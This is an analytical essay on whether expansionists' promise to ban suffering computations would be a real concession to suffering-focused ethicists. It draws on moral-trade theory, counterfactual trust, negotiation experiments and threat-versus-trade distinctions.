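# Would a ban on suffering computations be a real concession from those who want a large, flourishing future?

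## The proposed bargain and the two sides to it

People who think about the distant future disagree over whether humanity and its descendants should settle space. One camp favours settlement because the energy and matter of other stars could support an enormous number of good lives. Another camp fears it because those resources could also support an enormous amount of suffering, much of it inside computers, and cares more about preventing that suffering than about creating the good lives. In a possible compromise, the worried camp would stop opposing settlement, and the eager camp would ban any simulated mind or software process that suffers. The worried camp might gain nothing from the ban, though, because hardly anyone in the eager camp favours suffering.

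In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Brian Tomasik (2011) offers a bargain on behalf of people he calls suffering reducers: "We'll let you spread into the cosmos", if those who want to spread give more weight to worries about future suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that works to prevent severe future suffering, publishes the essay, which Tomasik revised until 2019. Suffering reducers, he writes, would want a say in, for example, whether settlers spread wildlife and whether they create suffering simulations and subroutines. "More weight" is much vaguer than a ban, and a ban on suffering computations is best read as one way of making the offer definite.

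Tomasik's reasons for offering the bargain are mostly about power. He guesses that somebody will keep developing the technology whatever the critics do, and that the people who persist will end up with most of the world's power and will, by selection, be keen to expand. Suffering reducers have a tiny chance of getting everything they want by fighting these people, and a better chance of getting an appreciable part of it by bargaining. The two camps will also deal with each other repeatedly over funding and policy, which makes their situation an iterated prisoner's dilemma, a repeated game in which a player gains by cheating in any single round but both players do better over time if neither cheats. The best strategies in the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments of that game never cheated first. Tomasik recommends the same conduct, with temporary retaliation if the expanders make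 no concessions on suffering. He reports that he resisted the idea of bargaining until Carl Shulman, another writer on the long-term future, persuaded him.

In a companion essay, *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) adds that neither party needs to adopt the other's values. He has serious reservations about space settlement, but would let others pursue it because they care about it a lot, hoping that they keep up safeguards against suffering in return. Philosophers call this kind of exchange moral trade. It works because the parties' moral views differ, and it leaves each better off by its own standards.

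The offer responds to several ways in which settlement could multiply suffering. Settlers might take wild animals to other planets, and most wild animals die painfully soon after birth. They might simulate evolution on many kinds of planet, or whole wars to predict the outcome, in enough detail that the simulated creatures feel pain. Useful programs might contain parts that suffer. Tomasik also includes "black swans", sources of suffering that nobody has thought of yet. He considers ways in which settlement might reduce suffering too, but usually finds a counterpart that increases it by at least as much. For instance, the philosopher David Pearce has imagined "cosmic rescue missions" to relieve animals on other planets. Nobody has found any such animals, but settlers could export animals from Earth, which we know exist and can suffer.

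Tomasik estimates a probability of about 70% that settlement would cause more suffering than it prevents, leaving aside the effects of any compromise. This is a personal estimate, not based on a model, and it counts only suffering. He grants that settlement would plausibly increase happiness too, so an expansionist could accept his estimate and still favor settlement.

Computation matters more here than wildlife. Life on a planet captures a tiny fraction of its star's energy, and a civilisation that harvested more of that energy could run vastly more computation than biology does now. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, cite a published estimate of 10²⁵ minds around a single star, and another that humanity could eventually reach tens of millions of galaxies. If one in a billion of the minds around one star were in agony,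 10¹⁶ minds would be suffering, more than a million times the number of people now alive.

### Suffering-focused views

Suffering-focused moral views give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness or other goods. Knutsson and Vinding, who hold such views themselves, stress that the term covers a range of views with no sharp boundary, and that the usual concern is severe suffering rather than discomfort.

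Strong negative utilitarianism, at one end of the range of views, holds that an act is right only if no available alternative would leave a smaller total of ill-being. Happiness does not count. The philosopher Thomas Hurka objects that a strong negative utilitarian who could create either nothing or billions of ecstatic people, one of whom has a brief toothache, would have to create nothing, which he calls absurd. Knutsson and Vinding doubt that so abstract a choice tells us much about real priorities, and they see empty space as flawless, with nothing missing from it. Because a strong negative utilitarian places no value on the good lives that settlement makes possible in themselves, she gains only the promised reduction in suffering from the bargain.

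Weak negative utilitarians count happiness but hold that reducing suffering is generally more important. How much more important depends on their exchange rate, which is the number of units of happiness they require to outweigh one unit of suffering. A weak negative utilitarian with a modest exchange rate and an optimistic forecast might favour settlement without any bargain.

Pluralists combine the duty to reduce suffering with other duties, rights or virtues, such as respect for people's autonomy. Some go further and adopt a prohibition. Ragnar Ohlsson, in a 1979 Swedish dissertation, held it unacceptable to benefit people whose lives are already acceptable if this requires someone else's death, unbearable suffering or degradation. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016), most suffering-focused views are pluralist. The worried camp may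 therefore give up less in the bargain, because a pluralist who respects other people's projects may already have some reason to let them settle space.

Tomasik (2013), in *Three types of negative utilitarianism*, divides the view a little differently, into a pure version, a "negative-leaning" version, and a "lexical-threshold" version on which no amount of happiness can outweigh suffering beyond a certain intensity. He does not know which he accepts, and thinks the choice makes little practical difference. It may matter more for the terms of a ban. Someone who believes in a threshold wants above all to rule out agony, and could accept software that feels faint discomfort. A pure negative utilitarian has to count that discomfort too, because it adds up across 10²⁵ minds.

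### Flourishing views

A flourishing view is a moral view on which a large future full of good lives has great value. Expansionists are people who hold such a view and want to use the resources of space to create such a future. They disagree about what makes the future good, and their attitudes to suffering differ accordingly.

Classical utilitarians add up happiness and subtract suffering, giving each equal weight. In Sotala and Gloor's illustration, they may consider 10²⁰ happy lives exactly as good as 10²⁰ miserable lives are bad. Other things equal, they prefer a universe with many happy lives and no suffering. But they may accept astronomical suffering if a still larger amount of happiness is impossible without it.

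On an objective-list view, certain things, usually said to include knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for a person whether or not she enjoys them. People who hold this view have a further reason to dislike severe suffering, since a mind undergoing it probably has few of these goods.

There are also people who care about something other than how well lives go. Tomasik mentions "fun theorists", who want minds to explore ever harder challenges, and "complexity maximizers", who want a universe full of interesting patterns. Others simply want the human race to survive, and he points out that they are easy to satisfy because keeping the species going takes a tiny share of the available resources. A person who valued only complexity would have no objection to an interesting pattern that happened to suffer. Few people are like that. Most value a mixture of things, which Tomasik represents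 as a list of weights. One of his imaginary people gives happiness a weight of 0.94, knowledge 0.19 and complexity 0.28. Suppose a simulation lowers net happiness by 1 unit and raises complexity by 4. She would judge it slightly good (−0.94 + 1.12 = 0.18), although happiness is by far the largest thing she cares about, while someone who valued only happiness would judge it bad. The numbers are made up, but the example shows how a person can sincerely dislike suffering and still want to run a computation that contains it.

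The Center on Long-Term Risk offers a thought experiment on which the two families disagree. A man walks barefoot over painfully hot sand to reach the sea, and judges that the swim is worth it. A supercomputer that can produce states of consciousness directly could instead spend 10% of its capacity on hot-sand moments and 90% on swimming moments, with no memory or anticipation connecting them. A classical utilitarian would run the program if the pleasure exceeded the pain. Someone with suffering-focused leanings may object that the swimming moments do nothing for the painful hot-sand moments.

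### What a suffering computation is

A suffering computation is any computer process that contains suffering, whether it is a simulated person or animal or part of a larger program. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Dialogue on Suffering Subroutines* (2013), Tomasik distinguishes sentient simulations, which are explicit models of organisms accurate enough to be conscious, from suffering subroutines, which arise incidentally while a program does something else.

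Sotala and Gloor cite an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which a superintelligent AI studies human psychology by creating simulated humans detailed enough to be conscious, putting them in various situations, and destroying them afterwards. Bostrom calls this mind crime.

As an example of subroutines that might suffer, Tomasik imagines an AI working on string theory. It divides the work among many internal "research teams", which compete for computing resources by producing good results. The teams may be enough like agents to have experiences, and they need some motivation to keep working. A discovery might give a team a burst of pleasure on top of an already pleasant state, which Tomasik, borrowing from Pearce, calls "gradients of bliss". Or the teams might live in constant discomfort and get brief relief whenever they find something ("gradients of agony"). If both designs get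 the physics done about equally well, a ban on the second would sacrifice very little. Shulman, from whom Tomasik learned that subroutines might matter morally, points out that subroutines can also be happy and prefers the term "sentient subroutines".

The bargain and the dispute about the ban both assume that some computations can suffer, which is not settled. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger lists four conditions that he thinks suffering requires: the system is conscious, it experiences the suffering as its own, the experience has a negative quality, and the system cannot doubt that quality. Tomasik finds the list too narrow, because a depressed person may feel that the whole world is bad without attributing the badness to herself, and she still suffers. Sotala and Gloor note that what suffering requires matters because the simpler the processes that can suffer, the more of them an indifferent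 builder will create by accident.

Taken far enough, the broad view makes a complete ban impossible to keep. *What Are Suffering Subroutines*, a page on Tomasik's website Essays on Reducing Suffering, describes a paradise of simulated people who never have an unpleasant experience they could report. Their minds might still contain suffering parts, such as neural signals that were outcompeted for control of the person's behavior, and so might the operating system of the computer running them. Tomasik thinks the only way to remove all suffering at this level is to give up computation. He is unsure how much he cares about such suffering, and he has little concern for present-day software. A suffering reducer who cared a great deal about it and insisted on a ban with no exceptions would in effect withdraw permission to expand.

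### What is the suffering-focused side being given?

In the essay that contains the offer, Tomasik also warns suffering reducers against antagonising everybody else because, he writes, preventing future suffering is "something that everyone cares about". Sotala and Gloor likewise call the prevention of astronomical suffering a common interest of many value systems. If they are right, expansionists already have their own reasons to keep suffering out of their computers, so promising to do so may give the suffering-focused side nothing extra in return for standing aside.

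The answer depends on which suffering the ban covers and on what expansionists would do without it. Tomasik expects most people to support removing suffering where they can do so "without a big sacrifice to happiness or other values". A ban that covered only such cases might change very little. But he also expects that profit and power may take precedence over pity, and his examples in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* involve such conflicts. In one, a robotics company trains its machines with an algorithm that is extremely effective but makes them suffer. Campaigners demand a ban, and after a long fight the legislature lets the company use the algorithm only where it can show an ethics committee a clear need. This compromise restricts the company but gives the campaigners less than the ban they wanted. In another example, Tomasik compares suffering subroutines to pollution and imagines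 negative utilitarians offering the other factions stars and planets to switch to painless algorithms that cost slightly more. The offer would be unnecessary if those factions were going to switch anyway.

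## When a promise counts as a concession

A promise to ban suffering computations is a concession only if the expansionist who makes it would otherwise have run some of them and loses something by not running them. Finding out whether she would have run them requires some theory of how people with different moral views trade, most of which comes from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord.

### Moral trade and the default option

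In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) illustrates this with two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian because of suffering in the meat industry. Paul gives 10% of his income to charities that help the global poor, but he doesn't think animals matter morally and eats meat mostly for convenience. They agree that he will become a vegetarian and she will give 1% of her income to fight poverty. She had been giving about $100 a year to such charities and would not have raised this to 1% for the sake of the poor alone, nor would Paul have given up meat for the sake of animals. The trade secures several hundred dollars a year for the poor in exchange for a small inconvenience to Paul, and it roughly doubles Victoria's effect on animal suffering.

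Ord counts an exchange as moral trade only if a difference in moral views makes it possible, which excludes some exchanges that both parties think improve the world. For example, two charities might swap a car for a website redesign because they need different things, and they could do so even if their directors agreed about every moral question. People with opposed moral views can make a moral trade. Ord imagines that Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. Since the gifts would roughly cancel out and both of them like Oxfam, they agree to send it the $2,000 instead.

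Ord contrasts trade with a local alliance, in which people with different moral views happen to agree on one issue. A utilitarian and a Hindu might campaign together for vegetarianism, each for reasons the other doesn't share. Neither has to offer the other anything, because both already want the result. A bargain over suffering computations could be either a trade or an alliance. If expansionists are like Paul and don't care about the minds in question, they can offer a ban in exchange for something they want. But if they are like the Hindu campaigner, the suffering-focused side would be giving something up for a ban that expansionists already supported. Most expansionists are probably somewhere in between, like a Paul who dislikes factory farming but not quite enough to change his diet.

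Ord represents the choice as a graph. Each option open to the two parties is a point. Its height shows how choiceworthy it is on the first party's moral view, and its distance to the right shows how choiceworthy it is on the second party's. An option is Pareto optimal if no other option is better on one view and at least as good on the other. One point is the default, or baseline, which is what happens if the parties don't trade. A party who is free to refuse will not accept anything worse than the default, so only the points above it and to its right are candidates for a deal. Each party's "moral surplus" is the distance from the default to the chosen point, measured along that party's axis.

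The surplus from an option therefore depends on where the default lies. Suppose height on the graph shows how good an outcome is on the suffering-focused view, and the option is to settle space under a ban. If the default is settlement by people who tolerate any amount of suffering, the option lies far above it and offers a large surplus. If the default is settlement by people who remove nearly all suffering for their own reasons, the two points are close together and the surplus is small. The future under the ban is equally good in both cases, but in the second the ban makes little difference. Ord adds that when two moral views are similar, the points cluster around the rising diagonal, since what is good on one view tends to be good on the other. Two parties who agreed completely would pick the same option without bargaining.

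Sometimes no option beats the default for both parties. In Ord's example, two people could achieve more by working together on one project, but each would slightly rather work alone on her own project than join the other's. They can flip a coin to choose the project, or the one whose project they choose can redirect some of her charitable giving to the other's favourite cause. Similarly, expansionists who would refuse a ban on its own might accept it if they got something in exchange, such as the stars and planets that Tomasik imagines negative utilitarians handing over in return for painless algorithms.

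### Factual and counterfactual trust

Ord thinks lack of trust is the main practical obstacle to moral trade, and he divides it into two problems. One is a lack of factual trust, which is confidence that the other party will do what it promised. Victoria can't watch Paul's every meal, but she can ask him once a year whether he is keeping his promise and stop donating if he isn't. This turns a single exchange into a repeated one that both have a reason to continue. Strangers could put money in escrow and forfeit it if they cheat.

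Counterfactual trust is confidence that the other party would not have done the promised thing anyway. Shoppers rarely need to think about it. In *Counterfactual Trust* (2014), a blog post on Ord's idea, Jeff Kaufman observes that someone buying milk doesn't worry that the store would have given it to her for free. Victoria, however, has to worry that Paul was about to give up meat anyway. He may have been wavering for months, and even he may not know what he would have done. A contract doesn't help, because it can penalise Paul for what he does but not for what he would have done without the deal. Spreading the deal over many years helps with factual trust but makes counterfactual trust harder, since nobody can say what Paul would have been eating a decade from now.

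The difficulty grows as the parties' interests converge. Ord says trade between friends can be awkward to arrange because part of being your friend is wanting you to have what you want. A friend, unlike a greengrocer, may well have given you the fruit for nothing. Yet Ord also thinks friends are among those best placed to solve the problem, because they can believe each other about what they would otherwise have done. He expects this counterfactual trust to be easiest between friends, or people of known moral character, in deals that last about a year.

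A ban on suffering computations is meant to last as long as computers do, and most of the people it would bind do not exist yet. An expansionist today can sincerely report what she would do without it, but she knows very little about what settlers in another galaxy would run in ten thousand years. Carbon offsets raise a milder version of this problem. An outside evaluator estimates what emissions would have been without a project from the record of similar forests or factories, but settled galaxies have no such record. The overlap in values also makes it harder to show that the ban is a concession, because evidence that an expansionist hates suffering suggests both that she will keep the ban and that she would have avoided these computations anyway.

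### Counting from the baseline

Suppose that settlers who showed no restraint would create 1,000 units of suffering. The actual expansionists would remove 900 of these for their own reasons, perhaps because the suffering serves none of their purposes. A complete ban would then remove only the remaining 100. A suffering reducer who compares the ban with no restraint will think she is getting a reduction of 1,000 units, and if she bases what she offers in return on that figure, she will offer ten times too much.

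She may also be unsure whether the expansionists would have removed the last 100 units without the ban. If there is a 0.8 chance that they would have removed these too, the ban has only a 0.2 chance of making a difference, and its expected contribution is 0.2 × 100 = 20 units.

| What expansionists would do without a deal | Expected suffering without a ban | Expected suffering a ban removes |
|---|---|---|
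| Show no restraint | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Remove 900 units | 100 | 100 |
| Remove 900 units, with a 0.8 chance of also removing the rest | 20 | 20 |

In the last case, someone who bargains as if the promise conceded 1,000 units gives up fifty times too much in return. Even someone who has subtracted the first 900 gives up five times too much.

The table assumes that the expansionists keep their promise. The value of a ban to the suffering-focused side is the expected suffering without the agreement minus the expected suffering with it, and the second figure will rarely be zero. Cheating is also most likely where the ban matters. The expansionists will find the ban easy to keep in the 0.8 of cases where they would have removed the last 100 units anyway, but in the other 0.2 they would rather not comply. If they keep it in half of those cases, the ban's expected contribution falls to 0.2 × 0.5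 × 100 = 10 units. They would still be complying in 90% of cases overall, so the compliance rate alone would make the ban look more effective than it is.

Removing ten or twenty units of suffering may still be well worth it, and a suffering reducer who gives up less than that in exchange has done well. She should also be delighted to learn that expansionists would have removed most of the suffering unasked. The political scientist Krzysztof Pelc, in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, an early draft that builds on Ord, thinks that welcoming shared values in this way separates moral trade from ordinary trade. Someone who likes blueberries is glad to have a neighbour who prefers raspberries, because the two can swap. Victoria would be happier if Paul already cared about animals and she had no need to trade with him. So the overlap in values means that the suffering-focused side should give up less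 in a trade, and it also makes the future look better to that side.

The same reasoning applies to what suffering reducers offer in return. Ord points out that Paul has to trust that Victoria wouldn't have increased her donations anyway. In the bargain over space, suffering reducers offer to stop opposing settlement, but Tomasik gives them only a tiny chance of getting everything they want by fighting. If their opposition would have changed little, they give up little by dropping it, and expansionists would concede too much if they acted as though it could have stopped them. The deal might still be fair, with each side conceding only a little.

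### Why cheap promises are useful, and suspect

A concession has to involve some sacrifice, but the sacrifice can be small. Paul enjoys many vegetarian dishes, so his side of the deal is only a minor inconvenience to him, yet Victoria values it as much as her own vegetarianism. Pelc explains such cases by comparative advantage, the economist's idea that each party should supply whatever takes the least sacrifice from it relative to the other. In his example, a vegetarian who doesn't care what software she uses agrees to give up proprietary programs for a year. In return, a campaigner for open-source software who doesn't much care what he eats gives up meat for the year.

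Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill apply similar reasoning to the far future in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay published by the research organisation Forethought. They write that even if most people care little about the welfare of digital beings, a minority that does care could bargain for large improvements, provided the majority would give up little to make them. They also warn that similar views can leave less room for trade than different ones. In their example, Annie and Bob both value worship but worship different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob probably each have more to gain from a deal with Claudia than from one with each other, because no single act of worship can honour both gods.

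Expansionists who are indifferent to digital suffering would therefore make good trading partners. Expansionists who dislike it might also promise a ban in return for little, but because they already planned to do without the suffering. Suppose an expansionist would lose the output of five stars by replacing a painful algorithm with a painless one, and would give up only two stars to end the suffering. Left to herself, she keeps the painful algorithm. The suffering-focused side would give up fifty stars to stop it. Any transfer to her of between three and fifty stars then makes both sides better off, since the switch loses her five stars and is worth two to her.

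Now suppose she would give up six stars to be rid of the suffering. She would then replace the algorithm without being asked. If somebody offered her fifty stars to do it, she would happily accept, but the offer would not prevent any suffering.

The more the expansionist dislikes the suffering, the less she needs in exchange for a ban. If her dislike is worth four stars, she needs one star. At 4.9 she needs a tenth of a star, and above five she needs nothing. The suffering-focused side therefore gets its best bargains from people who need almost nothing, but it is very hard for an outsider to distinguish them from people who would accept the ban anyway. This is a reason to make low offers, because giving a tenth of a star for something that would have happened anyway wastes very little, while giving fifty wastes a great deal. However, the expansionist has a strong incentive to say that her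 dislike is worth two stars when it is worth six.

### Feigned reluctance and missed agreement

People did something similar in a laboratory simulation described in *A nasty but effective negotiation strategy* (O'Connor and Carnevale, 1997). They negotiated several issues, including one on which both sides wanted the same outcome. In 28% of negotiations, participants pretended to want the opposite on that issue, then "gave way" and asked for something in return. They did this more often when they had individualistic motives and less often when both parties had realised that they wanted the same thing. Those who used the tactic got favourable outcomes.

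*The Misrepresentation Game* (Gratch, Nazari and Johnson, 2016) illustrates how someone can gain by pretending to value what they give up. A man and a woman are dividing three apples and three oranges. He values every piece of fruit at $5, while she values an apple at $10 and has no use for oranges. If both are honest, she can take two apples and leave him the rest, which gives each of them $20 in value. But if she tells him that she likes all fruit equally, an even split looks fair, so she can let him have the oranges and take all the apples. She then gets $30 in value and he gets $15, though he believes that he got half. An expansionist with no use for suffering computations could likewise pretend that giving them up is a sacrifice, and ask for a galaxy in return.

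The three researchers then tested how people react to the lie. They recruited 75 people online, divided them at random into three groups, and asked them to imagine negotiating over fruit with a partner whose statements they could read. Every group got the same offer. When the partner falsely claimed to have the same preferences as the participant, 88% accepted. Only 58% accepted when the partner was honest about wanting something different, since they could see that this partner was keeping most of the gains. Participants also rated the liar's offer as fairer, at 3.73 on a five-point scale against 2.81, and trusted the liar no less. The exact percentages mean little because each group had only about 25 people and the negotiation was imaginary, but the direction is plausible. People judge an offer partly by what they think the other side is giving up, so a partner who exaggerates that sacrifice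 makes the same offer look better.

Most negotiators in a laboratory exercise can lie about a preference without later consequences, but an expansionist who publicly claimed to want suffering computations would shock her own allies, most of whom think suffering is bad. However, O'Connor and Carnevale found a quieter version of the tactic, in which a negotiator keeps silent about her real preference when the other side makes a generous offer. This version requires no lie, and suffering reducers have made it easy by publishing their offer first. An expansionist who had always meant to avoid suffering could accept the offer without mentioning that.

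Gratch and colleagues propose catching a liar by offering the deal in reverse. The man could suggest that he take all the apples and she take all the oranges. If she really likes all fruit equally, she should be just as content. A suffering reducer could try something similar with an expansionist who says that a ban would be as bad for her as losing ten galaxies. The reducer could let her either accept the ban or give up ten galaxies and keep her freedom to run the computations. If the ban really is that bad for her, she should find the two options about equally attractive. If she had no plans to run the computations, she will strongly prefer the ban. The drawback is that an honest expansionist might choose to keep the computations, and the suffering-focused side would then have to put up with them.

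People also make the opposite mistake of overlooking real agreement. Thompson and Hastie (1990), in *Social perception in negotiation*, found that a substantial number of negotiators failed to notice that their interests on an issue were completely compatible with the other party's, and settled for worse agreements as a result. Thompson and Hrebec (1996), in *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making*, conducted a meta-analysis of 32 experiments on this failure and judged it pervasive. They call it the lose-lose effect, because both parties end up with less than they could easily have had. Sometimes people settled for the worse outcome even after realising that they wanted the same thing.

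Involvement seems to make such agreement harder to see. In one experiment in *They saw a negotiation*, bystanders with no stake in a negotiation noticed compatible interests more often than the negotiators did. In a second experiment, high involvement made partisan observers less accurate and nonpartisan observers more accurate, and a third gave the same result. Suffering reducers and expansionists who have argued with each other for years may misjudge how much they agree.

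In the bargain, this mistake would lead suffering reducers to assume that expansionists want the suffering, or at least don't mind it. They might then ask for a partial ban when they could have had a complete one without conceding anything, or keep fighting settlement and get no ban. They would also be easy to deceive, because, as Gratch and colleagues point out, people who expect the other side's interests to oppose their own readily believe a liar who says they do. So suffering reducers can go wrong by trusting expansionists too little as well as by conceding too much to them, and we can't tell from the laboratory results which error is more likely in a dispute between moral camps.

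### Would people make such trades at all?

Pelc put the question to Americans in two survey experiments. In the first, he asked 2,244 people to imagine that they had $100 for a political cause and that someone called Taylor intended to give $100 to the opposing cause. He then asked whether they would agree that both should instead give to a charity they had chosen, such as a children's hospital. 86.2% agreed when the causes were the Democratic and Republican parties, and 73% agreed when they were the two sides of the abortion debate.

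Pelc then made the deal less attractive. In the first four days of November 2024, at the end of a presidential campaign, he offered 2,139 Democrats and Republicans a similar trade with a supporter of the other party, with the money going to public parks. About 83% accepted. Moderate partisans were more willing than strong ones (88% versus 78%), but describing the other person as moderate or strongly committed made almost no difference. This is a little surprising, because a committed opponent gives up more by not donating, so persuading him to stop should be worth more. Pelc suspects people's reluctance to deal with a committed opponent cancels out the greater gain.

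The first survey also asked people what might make them hesitate. In the version about political parties, 305 of 1,122 worried that Taylor would not keep to the deal, 160 thought people shouldn't make deals based on moral or political beliefs, and 44 felt they would be betraying their own beliefs. In the abortion version, 140 felt they would be betraying their beliefs. Telling people beforehand that members of Congress trade votes made them less willing to accept, although Pelc had expected it to make such deals seem normal.

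These results suggest that many people have no objection in principle to bargaining with a moral opponent, although no respondent handed over any money. The question did not test counterfactual trust, because it stated what Taylor would otherwise do with the money. Respondents did not have to wonder whether Taylor had already planned to give to the hospital, and the worry about Taylor that they could choose was about factual trust. Pelc acknowledges the problem elsewhere in the paper, noting that each party has an incentive to exaggerate the strength of its beliefs so that the other thinks it is getting a better deal.

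### When paying for restraint rewards threats

So far the expansionist has at most exaggerated what she wanted to do. She might also change her plans because somebody is willing to pay her to drop them. Ord mentions a man who thinks animals don't matter and starts eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. Kaufman imagines a neighbour who is considering adding a second storey that would block your view of the sea. If she wants the extra floor, but less than you want the view, you both gain when you pay her not to build. But she may have proposed it only to get paid, and you can't easily tell. Kaufman suggests that people prohibit such deals as extortion for this reason, even though some would benefit both sides.

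In the 1,000-unit example, the expansionists leave 100 units of suffering in place at the baseline. Suppose one of them learns that suffering reducers will make concessions in proportion to the units a ban removes, and announces a program that would create another 400 units and serve no other purpose. If suffering reducers treat the announcement as the new baseline, a ban now seems to remove 500 units, and they would have to give up five times as much for the same result. If they refuse and he goes ahead, there will be 500 units of suffering instead of 100.

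Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish threats from trades by their effect on the person who receives the proposal. When two people trade, both can agree that their commitments leave the world no worse. In their example of a threat, Bob cares about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't, so she threatens to mistreat a great many unless he gives her resources for purposes he thinks worthless. Whether he agrees or refuses, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. A useful test is whether she would have mistreated the animals even if she had nothing to gain from Bob. The robotics company in Tomasik's example passes this test, because it uses its painful algorithm to train better machines and would do so even if no campaigner had ever heard of it. Paying the company to stop would therefore be a trade, even if the campaigners resented it. Suffering reducers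 also pass the test when they offer to stop opposing settlement, provided that they oppose it because they think it harmful and not to gain something to bargain with.

An expansionist who says that there will be 1,000 units of suffering without a deal could be warning, bluffing or threatening. If she would have shown no restraint even without negotiations, she is giving an honest warning. If she would have removed 900 of those units anyway and still intends to, she is bluffing. If she would have removed them but now intends to leave them in place unless the other side makes concessions, she is making a threat. This threat is hard to believe from an expansionist who hates suffering, because carrying it out would go against her own values. One who cares only about complexity or survival would have much less reason to hold back.

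The suffering-focused side is unusually vulnerable to such threats. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that on views that weigh bad things more heavily than good ones, even a small share of resources spent on carrying out threats could destroy most of the future's value. A party can also lose most of its resources to extortion without anyone carrying out a threat. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not looked into the subject deeply, and that researchers hesitate to publish on it because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them.

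Ord is less worried about bad incentives. He concedes that they could greatly reduce the value of moral trade in some areas, but doubts that they could make it harmful overall, because people who came to believe that their offers made things worse would stop making them. This is a fair answer for Victoria, who can stop paying people to give up meat, but it helps less against Alice, who can threaten Bob without an offer from him. A suffering reducer can announce that she will pay people only to refrain from things they would have done with no prospect of payment, but she then has to judge what they would have done.

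A ban that bound everyone would also prohibit computations run purely to cause suffering in order to extort people who can't bear it. The ban could then be worth more than the 20 units in the example, since that figure counts only the suffering that expansionists would create for their own purposes. This protection would depend on enforcing the ban against people who deliberately break the rules. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it is not obvious that groups with different values would accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or that the system would last if they did.

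## The case that flourishing views already want the ban

Suppose a researcher simulates a woman to study pain, finishes the study, and forgets to switch off the program. She stays in agony for a thousand years. Nobody watches her, learns from her or makes money from her. Her suffering is gratuitous, meaning it serves nothing an expansionist values. If every kind of expansionist would want the program stopped, a promise to stop such programs is no concession.

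Someone who thinks the ban is an empty concession would add that nearly all suffering in computers will be gratuitous, because engineers will usually be able to replace a painful program with a painless one that works as well. This position has no well-known advocate, so the case for it has to be assembled from arguments that people made for other purposes. People who stress how much the two camps agree usually want to encourage cooperation, not to argue that suffering reducers should concede less in return for a ban. For example, *Common ground for longtermists* (Baumann 2020) lists goals that both camps share, such as avoiding severe conflicts and thinking carefully before using powerful technologies, but doesn't discuss a ban.

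### What each view implies about pointless agony

For a classical utilitarian, the woman's thousand years of agony reduce total well-being, and no benefit to anyone offsets the loss.

A prioritarian gives a benefit more weight the worse off its recipient is. She thinks it matters more to raise someone's well-being from −100 to −90 than from 90 to 100. If she gives a neutral life a value of zero, a life at −100 takes away more value than a life at 100 adds, because each step down matters more than the one before. She therefore objects to the simulation even more strongly than a classical utilitarian does, and her view is already partway towards a suffering-focused one.

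On objective-list theories, the agony leaves her with almost none of the goods on the list. Anyone who counts pleasure as a good, as some of these theorists do, has similar grounds for counting pain as a bad. It would therefore be odd to hold a view that lists only goods, on which her life would merely lack value and there might be no reason to end it.

On a preference-based view, things go well for someone when she gets what she wants, and a person in agony usually wants it to stop more than she wants anything else. But engineers could choose what a digital mind wants. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Shulman and Bostrom imagine minds with preferences that are very easy to satisfy, such as a preference that somebody press a particular red button at least once. An engineer could presumably also build a mind that suffers terribly and wants to carry on, and a strict preference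 theorist would not object for its sake. Bostrom and Shulman reject that conclusion in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), where they propose that we try not to create a mind that is likely to be miserable, even if it would approve of its own creation.

Many people who care about rights think that nobody may torture a person without her consent, whatever anyone else gains by it. They would object to both the original experiment and the forgotten program, so their view rules out some suffering that a classical utilitarian might allow. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a similar rule for work: nobody should use an AI capable of informed consent without getting that consent. They warn that consent isn't always enough, because an unusually compliant mind could copy itself until it formed an enormous exploited underclass.

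However, a rights-based view protects only minds with rights, and a subroutine too simple to consent or refuse may have none. A believer in property rights might also hold that the researcher must switch off the program but that his neighbours may not search his computer to check that he has. A ban with inspections would then give suffering reducers something that believer didn't already support.

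Some people want to settle space mainly for the benefit of those who already exist, and see no moral reason to create new happy people. Many of them still think it is wrong to create miserable ones. Shulman and Bostrom note that on such asymmetric views, humanity should make large sacrifices to avoid creating digital minds with enormous negative welfare.

So many views agree about the forgotten program, for different reasons. *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction*, an essay on preventing astronomical suffering, makes the same point about families of moral theory, saying that consequentialists, deontologists and virtue ethicists can all give priority to preventing disasters with many very badly off victims. Shulman and Bostrom go further. They think humanity can thrive without producing "superhumanly bad lives", and that a policy acceptable to many moral views should include measures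 against producing them, even if humans have to give something up. This looks like what Ord calls a local alliance, in which nobody needs to be offered anything in return for joining.

### Two reasons to switch the program off

A classical utilitarian has a second reason to stop the simulation: it takes up a computer that could be producing happiness. In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, Shulman (2012) provides a way to calculate how much this matters. He defines "hedonium" as computing hardware optimised to produce the most pleasure per joule, and "dolorium" as hardware optimised to produce the most pain per joule. Call these amounts *H* and *D*. Without evidence to the contrary, he expects them to be equal.

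The worst pains we know seem much stronger than the best pleasures, but an engineer who builds a mind from scratch doesn't have to copy this imbalance. Shulman attributes it to evolution. A badly injured animal may lose all its remaining chances to reproduce, while a single act of sex gains it comparatively little, so natural selection favoured agony from injury more strongly than ecstasy from sex.

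Suppose somebody uses *E* joules to run dolorium. The result is worth −*ED* to a classical utilitarian. If she stops the program and leaves the energy unused, she gains *ED*. If she then uses the energy to run hedonium, she gains a further *EH*, for a total of *E*(*D* + *H*). When *H* and *D* are equal, this is twice the gain from stopping the program alone. A strong negative utilitarian would count only the first gain. The classical utilitarian shares his reason to stop the program and also has a second reason, because she values the hedonium the energy could run.

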